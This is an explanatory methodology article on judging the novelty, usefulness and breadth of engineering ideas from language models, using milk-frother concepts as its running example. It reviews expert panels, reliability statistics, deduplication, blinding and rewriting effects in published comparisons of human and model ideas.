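# How to judge the novelty, usefulness and breadth of engineering ideas generated by language models

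## What is judged, and why no objective metric exists

Engineers usually begin a new product by collecting concepts, which are short descriptions or rough sketches of possible solutions made before anyone has worked out dimensions, chosen materials or built a prototype. The team then picks a few to develop. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made collecting concepts very cheap. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reported in 2023 that ChatGPT-4 had produced 200 product ideas in about 15 minutes. For brainstorming in companies, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) gives standard estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars per idea. Picking concepts has not become cheap in the same way, because someone still has to decide which of the 200 deserve an engineer's time.

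Milk frothers illustrate the difficulty. *How Should We Measure Creativity in Engineering Design?* (Miller, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) examines 932 concepts that 141 engineering students sketched for a product that froths milk, as for a cappuccino. The brief called for a quick device that a consumer could use with minimal instruction. Obvious candidates are a battery whisk, a jar that the user shakes and a nozzle that blows steam into the milk. A plate that vibrates the milk at ultrasonic frequency is less obvious. The milk-frother sketches in *From Concept to Manufacturing* (2023), a test of AI models that read images, are stranger. Two involve bicycles, and an expert had rated a countertop jet turbine the most novel.

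### Why nobody can simply test a concept

A sketch of an ultrasonic frother can't be tested for performance because it gives no frequency, power or plate size. If an engineer filled in those values and the result failed, the fault might lie with the values rather than the idea. Much of this field takes its vocabulary from *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003), which accepts that an expert can usually estimate the quality of a concept, but without enough numbers for formal analysis. The paper also distinguishes judging an idea from testing what is built from it.

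An example from Shah and colleagues shows how much can happen between having an idea and testing the finished device. In a student contest, 46 devices ran on a fixed volume of compressed air, and the one that travelled farthest won. Fellow students and independent judges picked the same two entries as the most unusual: one that flung a projectile by releasing the pressure all at once, and one that worked like a catapult. The catapult went 200 feet, the projectile went less than four, and no other entry got past 26. Shah and colleagues did not treat these distances as scores for the ideas, because they could be measured only after the devices were built.

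The milk brief also has many good answers. A whisk, a jar and a steam nozzle can all froth milk, and the best choice depends on the buyer. A café owner may care most about speed, a student about price, and whoever cleans the frother about the number of parts. Manufacturing cost also matters, but nobody knows it until the design is detailed. Terwiesch and colleagues treat the quality of a new idea as an unknown draw from a distribution of possible values.

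Even when an evaluator has numerical scores, the ranking can depend on the weights. Shah and colleagues graded four designs for a connecting link on lightness and ease of manufacture, each on a ten-point scale. One design scored 10 for lightness and 1 for ease of manufacture. They gave lightness double weight, which puts that design first. If ease of manufacture gets the double weight instead, the same design comes last with the same scores. Engineering calculations can't settle which weighting is right, because that depends on what the client wants the link for.

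Combining novelty and usefulness into one score also requires judgment. If the two scores are simply added, an idea that could never work can still score well for being unusual. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean, which is zero when either score is zero. This rules out unusual ideas with no usefulness, but someone still has to choose the weights and supply the two scores. Shah and colleagues advise against combining the measures at all because, they argue, the total would have no clear meaning.

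### Novelty, usefulness and breadth

Psychologists most often define a creative idea as one that is both new and workable. Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, compares this definition with others that use three criteria, including one that adds surprise. Design researchers mostly use two criteria for individual ideas and also judge a property of the whole collection of ideas.

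**Novelty** is how different an idea is from a stated comparison set, which may be existing products, earlier literature or the other ideas in the pool. **Usefulness** is how well an idea would solve the stated problem for its users. **Breadth** is how many different kinds of solution a set of ideas covers. Many papers call usefulness "quality" and breadth "variety" or "diversity".

A novelty score can't be interpreted until the evaluator names the comparison set. A steam nozzle is old compared with the machines in any coffee shop, but if only three students in a class of several hundred draw one, a score that counts rarity will rate it highly. Shah and colleagues distinguish ideas that are new to the person, new to a society and new in history. Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues (2026) warn in *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity of ideation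 results* that a narrow comparison set inflates novelty scores. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of AI agents on machine-learning tasks, measures novelty separately against the agent's own earlier attempts and against a body of human solutions.

The choice of measure can change the results. Miller and colleagues had experts rate the milk frothers for originality, and separately had coders score each concept by how rare its features were among the 932. The two sets of scores had a very slight negative correlation (−0.11). The researchers wonder whether the counting method captures only rarity, while the experts were judging something closer to uniqueness.

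"Usefulness" covers at least three questions: whether the idea solves the problem, whether anyone can make it, and whether people would want it. An idea can do well on one and badly on another. A bicycle that drives a whisk would probably froth milk, and any workshop could build one, but few kitchens have room for it. A shaken jar works and costs almost nothing, so a customer might see no reason to buy a special one. An ultrasonic plate might sell very well if it worked.

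Researchers differ in which of these questions they ask. In Miller and colleagues' study, coders judged whether each frother would froth milk, was technically feasible, was easy to execute, and significantly improved on the original design. Zhang, Han and Ahmed-Kristensen (2025), in *Exploring the use of LLMs to evaluate design creativity*, use a similar list for hot drink containers, but ask about efficiency and about ease of use or maintenance cost, each compared with similar products. Sorensen and colleagues multiply a feasibility score by an effectiveness score, so an impossible idea gets zero however well it would have worked. Terwiesch and colleagues asked only whether people would buy the product. Anyone who claims that a model's ideas are "more useful" therefore needs to say which question the judges answered.

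Breadth is a property of a set of ideas, so it can't be measured for a single idea such as the battery whisk. The whisk, the jar, the nozzle and the ultrasonic plate together make a broader set than ten battery whisks with different handles. In an example from Terwiesch and colleagues about products for college students, an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser are similar because both are stands for comfortable reading, while a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is very different from both.

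Whether two ideas count as different kinds depends partly on the level at which they are compared. Sorensen and colleagues use the example of getting ice off a windshield. Melting the ice and scraping it away are different principles. An ice scraper is one way to carry out the scraping principle, and a mitten attached to the scraper is a detail. A new principle should add more breadth than a new detail, because it can lead to many further designs.

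High scores for single ideas do not guarantee a broad set. A model could propose twenty ultrasonic frothers that differ from every product on the market but closely resemble one another. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) scores ideas and sets separately for this reason. Breadth matters in practice because early estimates of usefulness are very uncertain. If the ultrasonic principle turns out not to work, all twenty concepts fail.

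### Who or what does the judging

With no test available, evaluators turn to four sources of judgement. They differ mainly in what the judge can be expected to know.

Expert panels are the traditional choice. In psychologist Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, people who know the field rate each idea independently, and the researcher averages their ratings. The reason to trust the score is that the independent ratings agree. An experienced designer can often see that a proposed frother would leak or cost too much. But such experts are scarce, and they need a long time to rate hundreds of concepts.

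Users can judge whether they want a product. Terwiesch and colleagues showed product ideas to college-age Americans, about 20 for each idea, who chose among five answers from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". A user can say whether a silent ultrasonic milk frother sounds appealing, but most users have no way of knowing whether ultrasound will froth milk.

Analysts follow a set method, whereas a panel rates ideas by impression. Some analysts code the ideas, recording features of each frother, such as what moves and what powers it, so that a researcher can count how common each feature is. Others solve the design problem themselves, so that the model's solutions can be compared with theirs. One method they use is TRIZ, a step-by-step procedure from the Soviet Union in which the analyst restates the problem as a contradiction and looks up general principles, drawn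 from patents, for resolving it. A second analyst can check the work against the written procedure, but someone still has to decide which features to code.

Automatic scores need no human judge once someone has set them up. Some use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Others come from a language model prompted to rate or compare ideas, and newer models can also read sketches. In *From Concept to Manufacturing*, GPT-4V placed the two bicycle frothers near each other and grouped three sketches that showed cups of milk. These groupings are sensible, but a cup of milk in a sketch has little to do with how the frother works.

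Evidence on these scores is mixed. *AI Judges in Design* (2026) found that, on certain statistical tests, AI judges of design sketches matched human experts about as well as the experts matched each other, and sometimes better. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to the prompt caused large swings in the accuracy of AI novelty judges, and the swings were larger when the ideas came from a language model. That work concerned scientific ideas, so the size of the effect may be different for frothers, but an evaluator would still be unwise to rely on a single prompt.

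### Agreement is not correctness

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same ideas agree. Validity is how well a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Judges can share an error in the same way. For *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, Kudrowitz, Te and Wallace (2012) had four people of differing skill draw the same four toaster ideas. They then asked 360 reviewers to rank the ideas for creativity, showing each reviewer one drawing of each idea. An idea was 2.3 times more likely to be ranked the most creative of the four when reviewers saw its best-drawn version. If every reviewer had seen the same attractive drawing of an uncreative toaster, many would have overrated it, and their agreement would have looked like good evidence. Text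 can cause a similar error, as Kornish and Jones (2021) found that people perceive longer descriptions as more creative.

Researchers usually report agreement among judges as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences among the ideas rather than from differences among the judges or noise. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, while an ICC near 0 means that an idea's score depends almost entirely on who rated it. An ICC can describe a single rater or the average of a panel. The panel figure is normally higher because individual quirks partly cancel, so readers need to check which one a paper gives.

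Miller and colleagues report that the average of their two experts' ratings had an ICC of 0.71 for the frothers' novelty and 0.75 for their quality, just above the customary threshold of 0.7. The ICC fell to 0.43 when the same experts gave one overall score for creativity, which is a practical reason to ask about novelty and usefulness separately.

None of these figures can reveal an error that all the judges share. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel to find one. Miller and colleagues suggest checking scores against patents, sales, customer reviews and funding, and also against something that should be irrelevant, such as the judges' favourite flowers.

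## Preparing the ideas so that the comparison is fair

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a language model invents better milk frothers than students do. If the engineer compares the model's best ten ideas out of a thousand, written up in polished paragraphs, with ten random student ideas in hurried notes, the model will probably win, but the engineer will have learned little about whether its ideas are better. Most of the precautions against this are easy, but the evaluator has to take them before any judge sees an idea.

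### Which ideas enter

Judges can rarely rate hundreds of ideas each, so the evaluator often has to leave some out. A random sample contains good and bad ideas in roughly the same proportions as the full pool. If someone picks the ideas by hand, those proportions change, and the score depends on the picker's skill as well as the model's.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research proposals by 49 experts in language processing with proposals by a model. Each expert submitted one idea, while the model generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic and an automatic ranker chose which ones went to the reviewers. In a separate condition, Si chose 49 of the model's ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were also the ranker's choices. Comparing one idea per person with a selection from thousands is a reasonable way to estimate what a company could get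 from a model plus a filter, but a poor way to judge the model's typical idea. Hand-picking also distorts any measurement of breadth, because a picker who avoids repeats makes the set look broader than the model's output.

Terwiesch and colleagues randomly sampled 200 ideas from the several hundred that 50 students in an MBA course on product design proposed in 2021. The students had been asked for physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. In 2023, the researchers generated another 200 ideas with GPT-4. For the first 100, they gave the model the students' brief and no examples (zero-shot prompting). For the other 100, they added six ideas that had scored well in an earlier class (few-shot prompting), then read the output to make sure that GPT-4 had not simply edited the examples. They also asked the model for 40 to 80 words per idea, to match the students. The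 student ideas averaged 63 words, and the two GPT-4 sets averaged 69 and 71.

It makes sense to keep ideas generated with examples separate from those generated without them, because examples change what a model produces. *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared a model's design solutions with crowdsourced ones and found that examples in the prompt made the model's solutions more like the human ones but less diverse.

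### What the ideas compete against

The student ideas date from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so they are almost certainly the students' own. Ideas collected from people today may include some that came from a chatbot. However, judges may mark down older ideas, because a product that was new in 2021 may be in the shops by now.

The choice of human participants also limits what a comparison can show. If a model beats MBA students, it may still not beat engineers at an appliance company. Crowd workers are the easiest group to recruit. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Generating Diverse Design Solutions* (2024) used 500 solutions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 4,000 from GPT-4, spread over five design problems. When pools differ this much in size, the larger one is likely to contain the best single idea and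 a wider range of ideas simply because it has more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues avoided this problem in their later comparisons of models by generating 2,000 ideas per model and drawing 100 at random.

The human and model ideas also need to cover the same topics, because reviewers might otherwise favor one side for its topics rather than its ideas. Si and colleagues let each expert choose one of seven topics and then took a model idea on the same topic.

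Comparing one model with another can help a team choose a model, but the team can't learn from it whether it still needs human inventors. Comparing a model's ideas with existing products helps to check whether a model trained on retailers' catalogues is repeating them. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked consumers to rate how novel ideas were compared with products they had seen, GPT-4's ideas scored only slightly below the students'.

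### Duplicates

Language models often repeat themselves. Si and colleagues put the titles of earlier ideas into each new prompt and asked the model to avoid repetition. They then turned every idea into an embedding and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. After looking at examples, they chose to count two ideas as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8. About 5% of the ideas, or roughly 200 out of every 4,000, remained after they removed the duplicates.

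A stricter or looser limit would have given a different number, so a claim that a model "generated 4,000 ideas" means little without the rule for duplicates. The same rule should apply to the human ideas. Removing duplicates before judges rate usefulness saves their time and loses nothing. To measure breadth, the evaluator should count the repeats before removing them, because a model that proposes the same battery whisk fifty times has a narrow range, and deleting 49 of them would hide that narrowness.

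### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Judges mark ideas down when they think a machine wrote them. Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024), in *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, found that raters were poor at telling AI ideas from human ones, yet gave lower scores to the ones they believed were AI-generated. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments on creative writing in which disclosing that AI had written a text lowered its ratings by 6.2% on average. The penalty may be different for engineering ideas such as milk frothers, and it may change as people get used to AI text, but leaving the source label off takes no extra work.

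Leaving off the source label may not be enough, because judges can guess the source from the style. One way to check is to ask people to guess. After Si and colleagues had put all proposals into one style, expert judges in a small trial identified the source correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. Judges who guess at random may still penalise ideas they suspect came from a model, but the penalty then affects human and model ideas equally.

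Order matters because judges get tired, and because a dull idea looks worse after a brilliant one. Terwiesch and colleagues randomised the order of the roughly 40 ideas that each respondent saw. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase every idea into about 100 words and showed all five judges the same shuffled sequence. Shuffling stops a judge from favouring one source, but it is safer to shuffle separately for each judge. If they all share one sequence, an idea that follows a brilliant one does so for every judge, and averaging their scores won't remove the error.

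### Do judges reward the prose?

In Terwiesch and colleagues' pool, the student ideas contain rhetorical questions, exclamations and personal anecdotes, while GPT-4's read like product listings, with smooth sentences about materials and features. A judge could easily think a product is better because its description is smoother.

Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, examined nine sets of ideas, on subjects from oral care to cake frosting. They found an overall correlation of 0.34 between the length of a description and its rated creativity, and of 0.14 between length and purchase intent. They attribute the link with creativity to longer descriptions making ideas seem more complex, which people take as a sign of novelty. They advise evaluators to standardise the length or adjust for it in the analysis.

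Correlations like these can't show how much the wording itself matters, because people with better ideas may also write more about them. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of research papers, likewise notes that papers that differ in style tend to differ in content and quality too. Isolating the effect of style therefore requires rewriting the same content in different styles and comparing the reviews.

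In Study 1b, Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4 each of the 200 student product ideas, with six of its own earlier ideas as models of style, and asked it to rephrase the student's text without adding details. The rewritten versions averaged 82 words, compared with 63 for the originals. A new panel of 203 people then rated both versions for purchase intent, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1. Each person saw 20 originals and 20 rewritten ideas, but never both versions of the same idea.

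Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.3, so the true effect could be zero. Even an effect of 2.3 points would explain less than half of the 5.9-point lead that GPT-4's zero-shot ideas had over the students' ideas in the main study.

The ratings of individual ideas changed much more between versions than the average did. Each version's score was the mean of about 20 ratings, and the scores of the original and rewritten versions correlated at only 0.53. The correlation would be close to 1 if wording made no difference and 20 ratings were enough to measure an idea's appeal precisely. At 0.53, an idea that scored above average in one version was, on average, only about half as far above average in the other. Some of that change may be a real effect of wording, if rewriting helped some ideas and hurt others by amounts that cancelled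 out. To separate this effect from chance differences between raters, a second group of people would have to rate the unchanged originals.

Chance probably accounts for much of it, though. The variance that Terwiesch and colleagues report implies that a mean of 20 ratings has a random error of about 0.06, which is as large as the lead of the zero-shot ideas. These errors mostly cancel when averaged over 200 ideas, so a panel of this size can compare two sources of ideas well even if its ratings are a poor guide to which single idea to build.

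All the versions under comparison need to go to the same panel, because two panels can score the same ideas differently. In the same study, the student ideas in their original wording averaged 0.404 with the first panel and 0.556 with the second. The first panel had seen them mixed with GPT-4's own ideas, which may have made them look worse, or the second panel may just have been keener to buy. If the researchers had compared the second panel's scores for the rewritten ideas with the first panel's scores for the originals, they would have credited rewriting with a gain of 0.16.

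Terwiesch and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may still have a pitching advantage over ordinary people, because their students had come through selective admissions and had substantial training in communication and pitching. The study also measured only purchase intent. Kornish and Jones found that length affects purchase intent less than it affects creativity ratings, so a panel that rates novelty or creativity might respond more strongly to the rewriting.

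### When rewriting changes the idea

Many evaluators deal with the wording problem by having a language model rewrite every idea in one style, but the rewriting can change the engineering. For example, a student might write "shake it in a jar with a spring inside", and the model might return a stainless steel coil in a leak-proof borosilicate jar. Judges of feasibility would then credit the student with a seal and a choice of materials that the student never thought of. The model can also make an idea seem less feasible than it is, by shortening a long description and leaving out a valve that the device needs to work.

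Instructions for restyling ideas can conflict with each other. Terwiesch and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 restyle all 400 ideas to test whether writing style was distorting their measure of breadth. (Style explained little, as 80 to 90% of the gap in diversity remained.) Their prompt forbids invented features and limits any change in length to five words. But it also lists mentions of materials and design specifics among the patterns to copy, which is hard to do without inventing them when the original has none.

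*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which compares machine-learning research ideas from several sources, goes further in standardizing the content. Every idea had to fit the same three sections within set word ranges, and every method had to include equations. The researchers also removed notes in which their own system flagged unresolved design choices, because no other source produced such notes and judges might have marked the ideas down for them. These steps make the texts look alike, but an engineering judge needs to know about unsolved problems to assess feasibility, for example that nobody has found a way to keep milk out of the motor. It would be fairer to ask every source to state its open problems.

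Terwiesch and colleagues used a quick automatic check, measuring the similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten text. This should catch a rewrite that has changed the subject, but it would probably miss a changed number or an omitted valve, because most of the words stay the same. In the study by Si and colleagues, Si compared every human proposal with its rewritten version by reading both. For frothers, an engineer could list the working principle, parts, materials, numbers and stated limits in each version without knowing which came first. The lists could then be compared to count the details added or removed. Human and model ideas should be counted separately, because a rewriting model may well alter rough human notes more than text that already resembles its own.

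Ideas need less rewriting if people and models fill in the same template from the start. Si and colleagues gave the experts and the model one template, with fields for the problem, the method, a step-by-step plan and a fallback, and rewrote the ideas only afterwards.

### Text, sketch or both

Students often draw their milk frothers, while a language model may supply only a paragraph. In *Bridging the gap in engineering creativity evaluations*, Ka, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) tested at Penn State whether an idea's format affects how well judges agree. They took ten of the student frother concepts, each a sketch with a short description, and cropped each one to make a text-only and a sketch-only version. Twelve engineering graduate students with no experience of judging designs, split into three groups of four, rated the ideas. Each person saw each idea in only one format, while an eye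 tracker recorded where they looked.

Raters' agreement on novelty was moderate with a sketch alone (mean ICC of 0.52) and with a sketch and text together (0.50), but poor with text alone. Agreement on usefulness was poor in every format, and was highest (0.34) with sketch and text together. When both were on the screen, 94% of the raters' longest fixations fell on the sketch, and some raters did not look at the text again after their first rating of an idea.

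These figures are rough. Each group rated only three or four ideas per format, and the ICC for novelty with sketch and text ranged from 0.18 in one group to 0.90 in another. Better agreement may also not mean better judgement, since Kudrowitz and colleagues found that the same toaster seems more creative when it is drawn skilfully. Still, if people look mainly at the sketch, an evaluator should not compare human sketches with paragraphs written by a model. One remedy is to have the same person draw every idea in the same plain style, and then check the drawings as carefully as rewritten text for details that were not in the original idea.

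### What to record

Someone who wants to repeat the evaluation will need:

- the brief, the full prompts, any examples in them, and the model's exact version and settings
- who supplied the human ideas, when, and what they were paid or promised
- the number of ideas from each source before and after every cut, with the rule for duplicates and the method of sampling
- every idea in its original and its final form, with the rewriting prompt and the results of the content check
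- the length and format of the ideas from each source
- what the judges knew about the sources, and how often they guessed right
- which panel rated which ideas, and in what order

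## Expert panels

Most design researchers ask people who know the field to judge the ideas. The usual procedure is Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), which she began to develop in the late 1970s for experiments on creativity. In a typical experiment, people spent about 15 minutes making a paper collage, and about ten artists rated the results. Cseh and Jeffries note in *A scattered CAT* that the technique has a reputation as a "gold standard". Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) set out its rules in *Consensual Assessment*, and these apply with few changes to product ideas such as milk frothers.

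### The procedure

1. The researcher picks judges who all have some experience of the field, and roughly the same amount. They need not have invented anything themselves, but they must have seen enough similar work to have a sense of what is good. For frothers, they might be people who design or test small kitchen appliances.
2. Each judge works alone. The judges do not discuss the ideas, and the researcher does not train them or tell them what counts as creative.
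3. Each judge sees the ideas in a different random order.
4. The judges compare the ideas with one another, and not with the best work ever done in the field. Next to a good espresso machine, every student sketch might score 1 out of 7, and the scores would be no help in choosing between sketches.
5. When the task is new, the judges also rate other qualities on separate scales, at least technical quality and, where it matters, appearance. The researcher can then check whether "creative" meant anything more to them than "well made" or "I like it".
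6. The researcher checks how well the judges agree, usually looking for a reliability of at least 0.70 for the panel as a whole, and only then averages the ratings of each idea.

Because the judges compare ideas within the pool, a score has no meaning outside it. A frother that gets 6 out of 7 in a weak pool may be worse than one that gets 4 in a strong pool. This is another reason to rate human and model ideas together, and it means that even the top-rated idea may not be worth building.

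### Why Amabile treats agreement as enough

Before the CAT, psychologists mostly measured creativity with written tests scored by fixed rules. Hennessey and colleagues argue that these rules only looked objective, because they often rested on the test-writer's own intuition about what is creative. Amabile instead defined a product as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is. In *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, Jeffries (2012) applies this definition to design research and concludes that the judges' agreement is enough to establish that an idea is creative, even though they may not know why it is.

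If we accept this definition, reliable ratings of creativity are also valid. Hennessey and colleagues write that if suitable judges independently agree that a product is highly creative, "it can and must be accepted as such".

The argument works best for qualities that depend entirely on informed opinion, which may include the creativity of a collage. It works less well for the qualities an engineer cares about. Five judges can agree that an ultrasonic plate would froth milk and all be wrong, because whether it does is a physical fact. Novelty is also partly a matter of fact, since a 1970 patent may already describe an idea even if no one on the panel has heard of it.

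Experts are most likely to make the same mistake when they have learned from the same products. A panel of engineers who have spent their careers on motor-driven whisks might all mark down the ultrasonic plate. In *Beyond New and Appropriate*, Kaufman and Baer (2012) defend expert judges on the grounds that only another expert can overrule an expert. But they see the irony in asking experts to judge work that may overturn the rules that give those experts their standing. They cite a study of how scientists received Darwin's theory, which concluded that younger scientists accept new ideas more readily, and a later study that contradicted it.

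Kaufman and Baer add that such revolutions are rare among the everyday ideas that most studies collect. That is a fair reply for a researcher comparing the average idea from two sources. It is less reassuring for a company looking for one exceptional idea, because the panel may misjudge that idea.

A company can reduce the risk by mixing backgrounds, for example by adding an acoustics engineer and a food scientist to the appliance designers. This departs from the rule that judges should have similar experience, and will probably lower agreement. If only the acoustics engineer gives the ultrasonic plate a high score, the average will hide the most informed opinion on the panel, so individual scores are worth checking wherever judges differ widely.

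### Who may judge

Because experts are scarce, researchers often use students instead. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether this works for poetry. The researchers collected 205 short science-fiction poems from college students, then asked 10 published poets and 106 other students to rate them for creativity. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22.

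Yet the students' average was highly reliable (0.94) because there were so many of them. The average of ten students would have had a reliability of about 0.58, compared with 0.83 for the ten poets. A researcher who used only students and checked only reliability would have noticed nothing wrong.

The gap between experts and novices was smaller for short stories. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) found a correlation of 0.71 between their ratings. Kaufman and Baer suggest that the gap depends on the kind of expertise a field requires, and they expect novices to do worst in the hard sciences.

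The closest test for engineering is *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013), in which 15 professional engineers with at least ten years' experience, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated five mousetraps from pictures, using several five-point scales. For effectiveness, the average ratings of both student groups correlated with the engineers' at nearly 0.8. For novelty, the correlation with the engineers' ratings was 0.71 for the engineering students and close to zero for the psychology students. For overall creativity, it was 0.52 for the engineering students and 0.29 for the psychology students.

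Kaufman and colleagues infer that people may need very little engineering knowledge to see whether a device will do its job. That may hold for mousetraps, which are familiar and which the raters saw as finished objects, but a rough sketch of an ultrasonic frother is harder to judge. The study also used only five traps, so the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.52 runs from about −0.7 to 0.96. None of these figures can reliably predict how well students would judge another product.

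People with some training may be a workable compromise. In the same paper, 41 people with partial expertise, including English teachers and students of creativity research, rated short stories, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with those of professional writers. An evaluator who can't recruit enough experienced appliance engineers could try recent graduates, after checking on a few dozen ideas that their scores correlate with those of two or three experienced engineers.

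More eminent judges are not always better. Kaufman and Baer point out that a Pulitzer jury would be a poor choice for judging poems by nine-year-olds. They also review a study of children's musical compositions in which music teachers agreed with one another but three composers did not. Hennessey and colleagues describe a similar case, in which art students and their peers saw clear differences in creativity among the students' works, but professional artists did not. For frothers designed by students, a product design teacher may be a better judge than a famous inventor.

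### What to ask the judges

Researchers who follow the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) strictly don't define "creative" for the judges, because a definition would replace the judges' knowledge with the researcher's. This makes sense in a study of what experts regard as creative, but an engineering team usually has a narrower question, such as whether a milk frother would work in an ordinary kitchen. If the team doesn't define what the judges should score, one may score the quality of the foam and another the cost of the motor.

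Defined criteria help judges agree, but that agreement is weaker evidence because it may come only from following the same wording. A reasonable compromise is to define each criterion and let the judges decide whether an idea meets it. For example, the scoring sheet can define a useful milk frother as one that works quickly and needs little instruction, and the judge can decide whether a steam nozzle would meet that standard.

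Researchers also have to decide how to label the scale. A bare scale uses general labels such as "poor" and "very good", while an anchored scale describes what particular scores mean. Anchors help when one judge is strict and another lenient, but a badly chosen anchor changes what the scale measures. *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models* defined a usefulness score of 0 as completely off topic and the maximum score, 2, as helpful given the problem. For a problem that asked for a lightweight exercise device for travellers, a handheld weighted bar scored 2, although few travellers would want to pack the extra weight.

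Separate scores are usually better than a single overall score. Miller and colleagues found better agreement with separate scores, which also show why an idea did badly, so the team knows whether to drop it or fix it. An overall score is still worth collecting because it can reflect a merit that the other questions miss. It is best to ask for it last, so that a first impression doesn't influence the other scores.

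Training the judges is the most disputed choice. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dollinger and Shafran showed non-experts 16 drawings with the scores experts had given them. The non-experts then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores for overall creativity correlated at 0.90 with those of five artists.

This is a promising result from a small study, but Kaufman and Baer point out that training breaks the rules of the CAT, that experts still have to score the benchmark examples, and that training on one kind of work may not carry over to another. An evaluator would therefore need frother designs as benchmark examples, rather than drawings or poems. The trainees would also learn any prejudice the experts had against ultrasonic plates.

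### What panels have found about ideas from language models

The earliest of these panels, in *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models*, is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a version of GPT-3, which predates GPT-4. The researchers had 100 solutions from the model and 100 from crowd workers for each of 12 problems. Two specialists in design theory rated the 600 solutions to three of the problems: the travel exercise device, a new way to measure the passage of time, and a device that spreads a light coating of powder. They scored each solution from 0 to 2 for feasibility, novelty and usefulness. On all three problems, GPT-3's solutions scored higher than the crowd's for feasibility and usefulness but lower for novelty.

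The two specialists often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters agree perfectly. Kappa passed 0.41, the threshold for "moderate" agreement, in only 4 of 18 comparisons. The researchers had already dropped a scale for general quality because experts disagreed about it so often.

The novelty result is also hard to interpret. The specialists had to judge each solution against existing products and the rest of the set at the same time. GPT-3 soon began repeating itself with small changes, so its low novelty scores partly reflect a lack of breadth. Its solutions were also shorter, which tends to lower creativity ratings. In response to the question about measuring time, one crowd worker described a zip line that keeps a dog in the yard. This answer scored 0 for feasibility and usefulness but got full marks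 for novelty. Such answers raise the crowd's average novelty score, but an engineer can't develop them into anything useful.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *How Generative AI Supports Human in Conceptual Design*, studied people designing with AI, so their panel did not rate raw model output. Twenty novice designers each had 20 minutes to design a baby chair and another 20 for a set of musical bricks. Five used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, five used the image generator Midjourney, five used both, and five worked unaided. The experiment took place in mid-2023, so the models were already old when the paper appeared.

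Five professional designers rated the 40 designs from 1 to 7 on novelty, feasibility, usability, range of functions and cost. The average kappa for their agreement was 0.66. Novelty averaged 3.20 for the unaided group, 3.98 for the ChatGPT group, 4.60 for the Midjourney group and 4.90 for the group with both tools. The difference between the ChatGPT and unaided groups was not significant. Feasibility, usability and range of functions did not differ significantly between groups. With only five people in each group, a couple of talented designers could account for much of any difference.

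The cost scale ran the opposite way from the others, because a high score meant an expensive product, even though its top label was also "perfect". The overall scores that Chen and colleagues report match a plain average of all five criteria, so a higher cost raises a design's overall score. The three AI groups lead the unaided group by 0.5 to 0.75 points on that average, but by only about 0.25 points each if the cost score is reversed. The designers also finished in about 30 minutes, or nine seconds per score, which is enough for a first impression but hardly enough to estimate what a baby chair would cost to make.

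Hu and colleagues ran the largest and most recent of the three panels. They compared 341 ideas from human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents, in which several copies of a model or several different models discuss a problem. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The human teams had up to 12 minutes for each problem. Five trained judges rated every idea for novelty and usefulness on ten-point scales. Before that, they scored 80 practice ideas per problem and met to agree on what the scores should mean, which the strict CAT forbids. The ICC for the panel's average rating was 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness.

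After the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1, the AI teams averaged 0.53 for novelty and the human teams 0.31. For usefulness, the averages were almost the same (0.58 and 0.57). The best AI idea scored much higher than the best human idea, but there were 13 times as many AI ideas to choose from.

The usefulness scores call for caution for two reasons. "Usefulness" included feasibility, but the model that rewrote the ideas was told to simplify technical language and, where an idea listed many specifications, to focus on the main mechanism. The judges may have scored both sources alike partly because this rewriting removed details that would have distinguished them. The problems also had little to do with frothers. They included plastic waste, staff turnover and how to get people to sing in the shower for 20 minutes.

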